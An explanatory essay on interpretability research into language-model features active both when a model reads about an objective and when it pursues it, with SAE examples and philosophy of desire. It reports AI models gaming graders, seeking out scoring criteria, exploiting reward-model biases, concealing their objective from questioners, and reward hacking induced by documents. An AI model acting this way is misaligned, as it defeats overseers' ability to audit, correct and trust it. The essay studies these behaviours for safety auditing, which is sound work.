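# Features that fire both when a model describes an objective and when it pursues one

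## What is a feature, and why might one fire on both descriptions and deeds?

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a language model computes between taking in text and producing the next word, and try to work out what those numbers represent in human terms. One of their main units is the feature, a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to be active when a particular concept is relevant. There are features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sadness and bugs in computer code. Others correspond to kinds of conduct, such as flattery or concealment, and some of these are active both when the model reads about the conduct and when it engages in it. Researchers have not settled whether such a feature can help cause the model's behavior or only represents what the text is about. The answer matters for safety audits, in which researchers search a model's activity for aims its developers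 did not intend.

In the April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a filter that flagged training transcripts in which any of a chosen set of features was unusually active. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the filesystem for files that would show how its work was to be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. But the filter also flagged transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept in question, or writing a story in which a character mentioned it. The researchers had a Claude model sort the transcripts into groups so that they could discard those cases. Reading an article about gaming a grader can therefore activate the same sort of feature as gaming one. In *Open Source Replication of the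 Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a closer match, a single feature that was active both on documents describing a grading model's biases and when their own model exploited those biases.

### From activity to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It computes a long list of numbers for each token and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the latest token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

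The individual numbers in the list mostly mean little on their own. The working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions, meaning patterns across the whole list, and that a model fits in far more directions than the list has numbers by letting them overlap slightly. To find the directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the activity at each token as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied one to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Write $x$ for the activity at one token. The encoding step gives each feature $i$ a level:

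$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i\cdot x+b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoding step then rebuilds the activity from the features that are on:

$$\hat{x}=b^{dec}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,W^{dec}_i$$

The vector $W^{dec}_i$ is the feature's direction. Training adjusts all the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

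$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{dec}_i\|$$

The first term grows as the rebuilt activity differs more from the original. The second grows with every feature that is on, which keeps most of them off, and $\lambda$ sets their balance. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which each feature contributes nothing until its level passes its own threshold, so how strong a signal must be to count as "active" depends partly on the tool.

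As a toy example, suppose the list has just two numbers and the SAE has three features: "news report" with direction (1, 0), "gaming a grader" with direction (0, 1), and "cooking" with direction (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder use the same directions with an offset of −0.5 for each feature, and let the decoder's offset be (0.3, 0.3). Take one token from an article about students who game a grader, and another from output in which the model itself is gaming a grader.

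| Token | Activity | News report | Gaming a grader | Cooking | Rebuilt activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the article | (3, 2) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | (2.8, 1.8) |
| In the model's own conduct | (0.4, 2.6) | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | (0.3, 2.4) |

For the article token, "gaming a grader" comes to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while "cooking" comes to −1.8 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −3.9, which ReLU sets to zero. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the token's loss is 0.48, of which 0.08 is reconstruction error and 0.4 is the penalty for the two active features. With every feature off, the loss would be 10.18.

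"Gaming a grader" is active in both rows, so it is a context-general feature, meaning that it appears in both describing and acting contexts. The two states still differ because "news report" is on in only one of them, and the later layers receive the whole list of numbers, not a single feature. A shared feature therefore does not imply that the model processes reading and acting in the same way.

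Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the activity halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activity. Some of the remainder is content that the dictionary missed. For example, the model could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. So the absence of a feature from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

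### How a feature gets its label

An SAE produces numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top 20 passages for each feature. For some features, they also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand activating passages fitted the proposed name. Passages that activated the feature strongly fitted the name well. Measuring how reliably a feature responds whenever its concept is present proved much harder.

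All of this evidence comes from the model reading passages from public web and book text, which included none of the Human/Assistant dialogues in which it normally works. The researchers also warn that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function.

Even when a feature has a function, its label can be a poor guide to it. For example, the researchers found features with the similar labels "code error" and "unsafe code". The "code error" feature is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on attempts to divide by zero, but not on typos in English prose. When the researchers forced it to a high level on a prompt with bug-free code, the model produced a false error message. The "unsafe code" feature is active on security vulnerabilities, and forcing it to a high level made the model write a vulnerability. From the labels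 alone, one might have expected both features to make the model write faulty code, or both to make it report faults. More surprisingly, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview work, strongly amplifying an "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model less likely to keep searching for credentials it should not have read, and it often stopped and refused.

Similar puzzles arise in ordinary conversation. When a person asks Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, features for destructive AI, entrapment and ghosts become active. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading malice into this, since a model may well use a concept of harmful AI to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless. In that case, the Assistant is talking about itself but only mentioning harmful conduct, not engaging in it.

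### Probes, steering and ablation

Researchers also often use three other methods. One is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property off the model's activity. For example, they might collect activity from honest and dishonest answers and fit a direction that separates the two. The version that needs the least computation subtracts the average activity on one set of examples from the average on another. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the model may not use it.

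The examples used to train a probe, or to compute any such contrast, can come from descriptions or from deeds. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic derived directions for emotions from stories about characters who feel them, and directions for personality traits from models instructed to act out different personalities. Applying the story-derived directions to the model's own behaviour assumes that descriptions and behaviour share representations. When such a direction then tracks or changes the model's behaviour, this gives the assumption some support.

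Steering means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity, or subtracting it, and watching how behaviour changes. In the toy case, raising "gaming a grader" from 1.5 to 6 on the article token changes the activity from (3, 2) to (3, 6.5), and the remaining layers work from the new activity. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, which here leaves (3, 0.5), to see what the model can no longer do. Templeton and colleagues do both by fixing a feature at a chosen level, with zero for ablation, while keeping the part of the activity that the SAE failed to rebuild. Otherwise, the damage from imperfect rebuilding would be mistaken for an effect of the feature.

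Ablation shows that the most active features are often not the ones that affect the output most. Given the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", Claude 3 Sonnet answers Sacramento. A "California" feature was among the five whose removal hurt that answer most, though it ranked only 97th by activity. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it is enough to show that how active a feature is does not measure its influence.

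### Why sharing is to be expected

A feature can fire on both descriptions and deeds partly because a language model uses the same layers and weights to read and to write. The same computation runs on every token, whether a user typed it or the model produced it, and each pass ends in a prediction of the next token, even when the prediction goes unused. Once the model has begun to act, its own earlier output is part of the text it reads. So a feature that is active during a deed may be registering what the text so far is about, just as it does when the model reads an article.

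The other part is what training rewards. In pre-training, the long first phase, developers train a model to predict how documents continue, and many documents are about people who want things. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior post, not knowing that he has long wanted the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what David wants, because his ambition makes a lukewarm reference likely. The same is true of politicians giving speeches and people arguing on a forum.

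A small experiment by Templeton and colleagues shows a representation of this kind affecting a model's output. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. The model favoured "sad" over "happy" as the next word, and the two features whose removal most weakened that preference were one for the need or desire to be alone and one for sadness. The feature for John's desire therefore helped determine the word the model produced, though this doesn't suggest that the model itself wanted to be alone.

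Training on text rewards a model for linking its representation of an aim to the behaviour that follows from it, because in most documents people who want something go on to act on it. This is the strongest reason to take context-general features seriously as candidates for motivation. The model learns the link before it is trained to play the Assistant, and when the Assistant is the character whose next action it must predict, the system carries out that action. But a story about Linda and David involves at least two sets of aims, and a model that represented "wants the job" without tracking who wants it would predict badly. Something besides the shared feature must therefore identify whose aim it is, and this argument doesn't show where in the model's activity that happens.

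### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic build this reasoning into a general account of AI assistants. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, which are characters whose words the model produces, such as real people, fictional people and science-fiction robots. They also propose that post-training, in which developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. They credit several earlier writers with the idea.

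In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pre-training yields a probability distribution over personas, and each training example acts as evidence about which persona the Assistant is. If training rewards output $y$ in response to input $x$, hypotheses under which the Assistant would have answered $y$ gain weight:

$$P(\text{persona}\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x,\text{persona})\,P(\text{persona})$$

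Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious. Suppose also that a malicious coder plants a security hole half the time, while a conscientious one leaves a hole one time in a hundred. A single training example with a hole in it then moves the odds to 99 to 50. Real training does not literally do this calculation, but the picture accounts for emergent misalignment, the otherwise odd finding that models trained to write insecure code may go on to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code.

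On this account, the characters have the goals. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to ascribe beliefs and desires to the network as a whole, but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, as one does to David. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion summary, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology one can discuss although he is not real. "The model wants this" would then be shorthand for a claim about the character the model is currently producing.

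If the account is right, features that a model learned from stories about people should also fire when the Assistant behaves in similar ways, and Marks and colleagues collect several kinds of evidence that they do. SAEs trained on a model before post-training usually work well on the same model afterwards, which suggests that many of its concepts survive. Features for inner conflict, holding back one's true thoughts and panic each fire both on stories about characters in those states and in the Assistant's own dialogues. The panic feature does so when the model faces a threat of shutdown. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a feature of the same type, whose strongest pre-training examples are "quotes from morally questionable characters".

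Research outside Anthropic has found similar evidence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of the features that control emergent misalignment in four openly available models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

Marks and colleagues caution that some features of a post-trained model are new, and that the reused ones may just be easier to interpret. In that case, researchers have mostly found reused features because those are the ones their tools can detect. The methods described above give some support to this concern. Researchers trained the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on text without any assistant dialogues and named the features using similar text. An act-specific feature, one active only when the Assistant is carrying out a behaviour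 or about to, would have been unlikely to enter the dictionary, and researchers would have had few passages from which to name it. The large share of context-general features among the named ones is therefore weak evidence of their share in the model.

A feature may also keep responding to the same texts throughout post-training while its effect on behaviour changes. In the Mythos Preview work, Anthropic found that a given feature's effect on behaviour often differed between stages of post-training. The scale of post-training also increased substantially during 2025, and Anthropic is less confident that the persona selection model will describe assistants with longer and more intensive post-training.

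## Where has the same feature been seen in both settings?

Some of the earliest examples come from Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature for secrecy, most active on passages about topics such as covert operations, and a feature for sycophantic praise, most active on lines flattering emperors and masters. When they forced the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed level, the Assistant used its scratchpad, where it reasons before answering, to plan a lie to the user. Doing the same with the praise feature made the Assistant gush over someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

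For both features, the published examples of natural activity were passages of ordinary text, and the researchers produced the matching behaviour by activating the features artificially. These examples don't show whether the features are active when the Assistant flatters or keeps secrets without intervention. The feature for inner conflict provides closer evidence, since it was active without intervention just before the Assistant claimed to have forgotten a word at a user's request, although a model of this kind cannot forget on request. But nobody had controlled what Claude 3 Sonnet's training data contained about such behaviour. A cleaner comparison needs a model that researchers have taught about an objective and then trained to pursue it.

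### Reading about an objective, then pursuing it

Many developers train assistants using a reward model, a model that learns from people's ratings to score the assistant's answers. If the reward model overrates something people do not want, the assistant can learn to produce it. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had trained a model to exploit such biases and hide that it did so, and four teams of people had investigated it. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt this model organism (a model given a deliberate flaw to test methods of finding it) from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which anyone can download.

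The model's training had three stages. In the first, the model learned to predict synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and give lower scores to health advice that encourages people to see a doctor. The documents were not in chat format, so the model learned about the biases much as it would learn about any other topic.

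The second stage trained the model to exploit the biases in conversation. The researchers sampled six replies to each user prompt. For four, they instructed the model to maximise a reward model's score and started its reply with a plan to exploit the biases. They did neither for the other two. Another model counted how many of the applicable biases each answer exploited, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raised the probability of the two highest-scoring answers relative to the two lowest. The researchers trained on 46 biases and held out five, and they tried to remove every example in which a held-out bias appeared or could have appeared.

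The evaluation used 100 prompts for each tested bias, all of which gave the model an obvious chance to exploit it. DPO increased exploitation of both the trained biases and the held-out ones, which the model had only read about. This is the best evidence in the experiment that training instilled something more general than 46 separate habits.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, gave a different result. The model exploited the trained biases more, but it exploited the held-out ones less than it had after training on the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some answers in which a held-out bias could have appeared but did not, and that the model learned to copy the omission.

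A toy calculation shows why DPO would avoid this. Suppose that adding chocolate to recipes is a held-out bias. The model adds a needless decimal place with probability $d$ and, independently, leaves out chocolate with probability $c$. For an answer with the decimal place and without chocolate, supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$-\log(dc)=-\log d-\log c$$

This pushes $c$ up, so the model learns to leave out chocolate. DPO compares the same answer with one that has neither the decimal place nor the chocolate. Apart from terms fixed by the model's starting point, it works on the difference

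$$\log(dc)-\log\big((1-d)c\big)=\log\frac{d}{1-d}$$

in which $c$ has cancelled out. The calculation explains why DPO would not suppress the held-out biases, but not why it made the model exploit them more. Sheshadri and colleagues propose that the contrast between good and bad answers taught the model to exploit whatever biases apply. Both versions of the model had read the same descriptions, so what the model did with them depended heavily on the later training.

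The third stage trained the model to hide its objective. A Claude model wrote conversations designed to extract a confession, and DPO favoured replies that concealed the objective over replies that revealed it. Before this stage, the model often explained its behaviour. In one conversation it gave the efficiency of photosynthesis both as a percentage and as odds of 1:28, and when the user asked about the odds, it cited biases in the reward models used to train it. After the third stage, it answered the same question by saying that it found odds a helpful way to express probabilities. Its confession rate in automated attempts to make it confess fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the objective.

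Concealment also spread to text in which the model was not speaking as the Assistant. The researchers gave the model the opening of a passage about an assistant that inappropriately puts chocolate in recipes, and let it explain the cause. Earlier versions of the model often mentioned reward models, but the final version almost never did. So training on the Assistant's replies changed how the model described an assistant in the third person. The two settings may share a representation of the objective, or training may just have suppressed the topic everywhere.

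### Feature 30277

Since questioning the model no longer worked, Sheshadri and colleagues looked at its internal activity. They used an SAE that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on the original Llama with a large collection of chatbot conversations, so it had plenty of assistant dialogue to learn from, unlike the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. But Goodfire trained the SAE before the model was given the objective, so the SAE could not have learned a feature that only the new training created.

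The chat format marks the start of each reply with a token for the word "assistant". At that token, the model has processed the user's message but not yet written anything. The researchers added up each feature's activity at that token across all the prompts in the DPO data and examined the 20 features with the highest totals, among which feature 30277 stood out.

In the trained model's replies, this feature fires on the tokens where the model exploits a bias. It fires when the model gives a country's population in brackets, adds needless decimal places, recommends films, urges the user to vote, or turns a contrast into a compare-and-contrast list. In the documents from the first stage, it fires on descriptions of the biases and on mentions of an "Oxford Study" about them. In the original Llama, it fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also on text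 about machine learning and AI.

Feature 30277 is an unusually clear example of a context-general feature because the researchers knew both what the model had read and what they had trained it to do. The feature is active on both film recommendations and decimal places, which have no obvious topic in common, so its activity needs explaining. Sheshadri and colleagues infer that the model learned a mechanism common to the different biases and connected it to what it had read.

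The feature's activity in the model's own replies could, however, be an effect of recognition. After the first stage, the model has repeatedly read about population figures in brackets as an example of reward-model bias. The feature may fire because the latest words match such an example, whoever wrote them. One test would be to have the trained model read a travel guide in which a human author gives populations in brackets. If the feature fired there too, its activity in the model's own replies would be poor evidence of an aim. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also don't report how active the feature is when the original Llama reads the trained model's replies, which would show how much of the link came from training.

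The activity at the "assistant" token is more suggestive, because there is no reply yet for the model to recognise. But any feature that is active at the start of every reply also tends to rank high by total activity. To connect the feature with a decision to exploit a bias, one would want it to be more active before replies that exploit one than before replies that do not.

The feature's original meaning does not help much either. Sheshadri and colleagues introduce it as related to reinforcement learning, where reward models are used, but they also found that it was polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. They think its activity on AI-related text may explain why it came to serve this purpose during training. That is plausible, but someone who had inspected only the original Llama could as easily have taken it for a chemistry feature.

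Above all, they don't report steering or ablating Feature 30277, so its effect on the model's behaviour is unknown. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), of OpenAI, describe a procedure that includes steering. They compare a model before and after problematic training and select the features whose activity differs most. They then steer the model with each feature while it writes many answers, and use another model to grade the answers for the unwanted behaviour. If subtracting Feature 30277 reduced the film recommendations, the decimals and the calls to vote all at once, that would be much stronger evidence that the feature plays a motivational role.

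### One objective or many habits?

Even a causal effect would not show what the feature represents. The feature can be part of a wish for high reward-model scores only if the model has such a wish, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

The held-out biases are evidence in favour, but the model's training data had described them. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested entirely new biases. They showed the model several news articles, one of which described a preference for, say, bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. A model that pursues high scores should adopt the preference more readily when the article attributes it to a reward model than to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. For the Llama model, the difference was small, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. A version built on Anthropic's Haiku did better, with the difference growing by 11 percentage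 points over training.

In 2026, an independent researcher ran a related test on the Llama model with 2,250 replies. The prompts stated a new preference, such as one for mentions of historical figures, and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. The model complied 80.0 percent of the time for reward models, 80.0 percent for peer reviewers and 78.4 percent for general readers. The experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about four or five points. It was also a fairly weak test, since almost any assistant will follow a preference stated so plainly. Still, neither experiment gives much sign that this model seeks out whatever reward models rate highly, and it may only do the things its training documents listed.

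Attempts to get the model to report its objective have been inconclusive. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small addition to a model's weights that makes it report the behaviours it has learned. When asked 100 general questions, the Llama model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one it had learned without direct training. It never reported trying to maximise reward-model scores. This would be expected if no single aim lay behind the behaviours, but the adapter's training had covered only one behaviour per model, so it may not have learned to report an aim that unites dozens.

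The model may also be poor at introspection. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked both the original Llama and the model organism 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours. Both answered so unreliably that the model organism may be unable to report its objective at all. Its confessions before the concealment training do not rule this out, because a model trained on many documents about reward-model biases can repeat their content without drawing on any objective of its own.

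My best reading of this evidence would be too strong if it denied the model an objective outright.

The spread to held-out biases still needs an explanation. But Feature 30277 could represent that all these biases supposedly get high scores from reward models, without representing the goal of getting high scores.

### Features of concealment

The same independent researcher also looked for features of concealment, using the data from the third training stage. In each of the 3,573 pairs in the data, one reply to a prompt hides the objective and the other admits it. The researcher ran every reply through the final model, averaged each feature's activity over the reply's tokens, and compared the two groups on all 65,536 features of the Goodfire SAE. With so many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so the researcher set the significance threshold for each feature at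 0.05 divided by 65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. The researcher reports that 43 features were significantly more active on the concealing replies.

One of the five features listed as passing has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high to pass, and the tests treated paired replies as independent samples. Other results are clearly significant despite these flaws, with p-values as low as 5 × 10⁻³⁰. The features themselves are less impressive, because they represent ways of wording an evasion that also appear in many innocent replies. Feature 53054 tends to fire on replies that open with praise for the question and then change the subject, and Feature 6725 tends to fire on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model".

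A bigger difficulty is that the researcher fed the model finished replies without the conversations around them, so the model was reading concealment rather than concealing anything. Running the same replies through the original Llama, which had no objective to hide, helps show how much of each difference comes from the wording alone. The table combines that comparison with a later one across the three training stages. Each number is a feature's average activity on concealing replies minus its average on confessing ones.

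| Feature | Original Llama | After the documents | After exploitation training | After concealment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The researcher concludes that features for deflection appear only after concealment training. Feature 6725 fits this well, but Feature 53054 fits less well because the original Llama already showed half of the final difference, which disappeared after training on the documents and later returned. For Feature 57634, the difference was larger in the original Llama than in the final model.

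Feature 33404 did not distinguish concealing replies from candid ones in the original Llama. It distinguished them most sharply right after training on the documents, when the model had not yet been trained to conceal anything and still confessed readily under questioning. The researcher reads this as a crude signal to hide something. But one of the biases described in the documents is that reward models heavily penalise answers that admit to flaws from training. A concealing reply therefore matches something the model had just read about, and the feature may have responded to that match. Nobody has reported steering or ablating any of the four features.

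### When descriptions alone change conduct

Behavioural experiments give a stronger reason to suspect a link between describing a behaviour and carrying it out. Several teams have trained models on descriptions of a behaviour, without examples of it, and found that this changed the models' behaviour.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues trained GPT-3 on statements about seven fictional chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then asked it to reply as each of them. Repeating one statement 300 times had no clear effect. With 300 paraphrases instead, the model performed the right task 17 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a model without the training. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they were much worse at acting on them.

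In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. They asked a small model, LLaMA-7B, for film reviews in English and scored each reply $y$ by

$$R(y)=\text{sentiment}(y)+10\cdot\text{is\_german}(y)$$

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and the second term is worth 10 points if the reply is in German. Models that had read about Pangolin found the trick, and after 500 training steps they answered in German 88 percent of the time. Models that had read the same material without Pangolin never found it. Once the habit was in place, the first group tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The description had led the models to the behaviour, but the behaviour no longer depended on it.

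In *the persona selection model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss a later experiment, closer to real assistants, in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. On the persona account, the documents serve as evidence about what the Assistant is like.

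Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested a behaviour closer to that of the Llama model organism: reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task. They trained models on documents that described Claude as either often or never reward hacking, without including demonstrations. In the largest model, the first set of documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and the second lowered it to 3.5 percent. Realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects and weakened most of the others.

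The second set of documents also made the largest model reason about reward more often, in 2.2 percent of replies instead of 0.5 percent, while making it hack less. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents stating that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. A monitor that looked only for reasoning about reward would have wrongly shown this model getting worse.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including descriptions of AI behavior from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, about one percent of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant. Models trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Documents about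 badly behaved AIs raised this to 51 percent, and documents about well-behaved ones cut it to 9 percent. On questions about situations the documents had not covered, the bad examples made no difference, while the good ones reduced the rate from 40 to 6 percent.

The benefit persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, models trained with the good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for models trained without them. Models trained with the bad examples also chose better than models with no added documents, and it is unclear why. The models were small and answered two-option questions, so the results are better evidence of what a model predicts an assistant would choose than of what a capable agent would do.

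Many of the good examples in this experiment describe an AI that considers a harmful action, such as deceiving its developers, and decides against it. Tice and colleagues found that adding such documents worked far better than removing text about AI from the training data, which only reduced the rate to 31 percent. What the models learned evidently depended on whether the AI in the text pursued a bad aim or rejected it, and not just on whether the text mentioned one. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues measured features, so it is unknown whether a feature for deception would be less active in the better-behaved models, or just as active but with a different effect on behavior.

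## What would make a feature motivating rather than merely descriptive?

A story about an AI that deceives its developers and a story about an AI that considers deceiving them and refuses are both about deception, so a feature for deception would probably be active on both. Chalmers (2025) describes the same problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, the model could be representing a command to kill humans or a command not to. Even if we knew the complete thought, we wouldn't know how the model was using it, because the model could believe it, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal.

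Philosophers have long argued about what separates representing something from wanting it, and about whether a single representation can both describe and motivate. Features that fire both when a model describes an objective and when it pursues one raise the second question.

### Direction of fit

Much of the debate goes back to an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, retold in Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995). A list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what someone has bought. Suppose eggs are on the list but not in the bag. If it is a shopping list, the mistake is in the bag and the shopper should go back for eggs, but if it is an inventory, the mistake is in the list and the eggs should be crossed off. Philosophers say the two uses have opposite directions of fit. A belief is like the inventory because it is supposed to match the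 world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the world is supposed to come to match it.

A shopping list and a record of what someone bought can contain the same words. To tell which one a list is, we have to see whether people correct the list or the contents of the bag when the two disagree. A context-general feature could likewise fit either role, with nothing in the feature itself determining whether it describes an objective or motivates the model to pursue it.

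In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) tried to explain direction of fit in terms of cause and effect. In a passage quoted in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* (Bromwich, 2009), Smith proposed that when someone perceives that *p* is false, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to endure and disposes that person to make *p* true.

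Researchers could test whether a feature works like a belief or a desire. For example, the Llama model that learned to put chocolate in recipes might have a feature for "this recipe contains chocolate". Suppose a user points out that the recipe contains none. If the feature works like a belief, it should become less active. If it works like a desire, it should stay active and make the model more likely to add chocolate. But a feature that only registers the topic would also stay active, because the word "chocolate" is still in the text. Staying active is therefore weak evidence of a desire, and the test depends on whether the feature makes the model more likely to add chocolate.

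Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, doubts that persistence separates beliefs from desires even in people. Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still believes they are equal, although they look unequal. Desires can also fade when people learn that they won't get what they want. Law cites Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women rated their health better than men did, though they were no healthier, and Sen's suggestion that the women had adapted to having less access to health care.

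Smith also argues that no single state could have both directions of fit towards the same content, because it would have to both disappear and persist when its holder perceives that the content is false. Bromwich replies that the two directions can concern different contents. Evidence can remove the belief that adultery is wrong, but the belief disposes someone to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. Law thinks that a state can have both directions even towards the same content, because different norms can apply to it. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it, the evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief and the money gives you a reason to keep it.

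Even if Smith is right, the objection does not rule out motivating features that are also active when a model reads. It concerns one state at one time, but a context-general feature is active at many times and could be part of something belief-like on one occasion and something desire-like on another.

### Content and attitude

Philosophers distinguish a mental state's content, which is what it represents, from the attitude, which is how someone holds that content. Believing that it will rain, wanting it to rain and fearing that it will rain are three attitudes to the same content.

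A common picture of belief and desire is that the mind contains sentences and two boxes. A sentence in the belief box is one the person believes, and a sentence in the desire box is one the person wants to be true. The boxes are a metaphor. A sentence is in the desire box if it has the effects that desires have, such as prompting whatever actions the person thinks would make it true. The picture fits naturally with representationalism, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe in *AI Wellbeing* as the view that belief and desire depend on factors inside the believer's head.

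If a model had separate boxes for beliefs and desires, we should expect the two to share features. Someone who reads about sailing and later comes to want to sail doesn't need a second concept of sailing. A feature for sailing would be like a word that could occur in a sentence in either box. Its activity would show that the model is representing something about sailing, but not which box the sentence is in.

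It is unclear what the belief and desire boxes would be in a language model. Chalmers suggests that a model's activations would encode the attitudes active at a given moment, while its weights would encode standing attitudes, which are usually inactive but can become active. A sparse autoencoder lists concepts, and Chalmers sees no clear published evidence that it also picks out attitudes such as goals. It might do so if some features marked an attitude and the model could attach them to what the attitude is about. As a partial precedent, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that a model links a name to a country by giving both the same values in a special part of its activations, and their probe used this to read off who lives where. A similar link between a marker for "goal" and a feature for "high score" would be a good candidate for a desire box, but someone who looked only at the "high score"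 feature would miss it.

Chalmers also distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what a state represents. Information is what the state correlates with or what normally causes it, and use is what the state causes. Researchers who name a feature after the passages that activate it most are relying on information. But the standard condition for desire concerns use. Roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. So a label based on those passages leaves out the evidence that matters most for motivation.

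Some features may not represent any content. Chalmers points out that people can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so a feature that is active during flattery might mark a trait or a disposition rather than a concept. If the same feature is also active on written descriptions of flattery, it is more likely to mark a concept, so evidence that a feature is context-general is also evidence that it represents a topic.

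### Representations that describe and direct at once

In the picture of boxes, a representation first has a content and then acquires an attitude. Millikan rejects this, holding that "content is an aspect of attitude". On Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on its function, which is roughly whatever its type has done that explains why it kept being reproduced. A representation is directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it towards bringing about what it represents. It is descriptive if those mechanisms can do their job properly only when what it represents is true.

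A hen's food call meets both conditions. It is directive because its function is to bring the chicks to the food, and descriptive because it can get them fed only if there is food there. The call leads directly to movement, without the chicks having to form a belief about where the food is, combine it with a desire to eat and infer that they should go. Millikan names such representations "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and thinks that they are more primitive than beliefs and desires, which are useful only to an animal that can combine them.

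Millikan thinks human intentions probably work in a similar way. If you intend to be at the market at noon, the representation that gets you there can also stop you from arranging a phone call for that time, and it would be wasteful for the brain to keep a second copy for planning. Millikan also cites cells in monkeys that fire both when a monkey is about to grasp food and when it sees another monkey do so.

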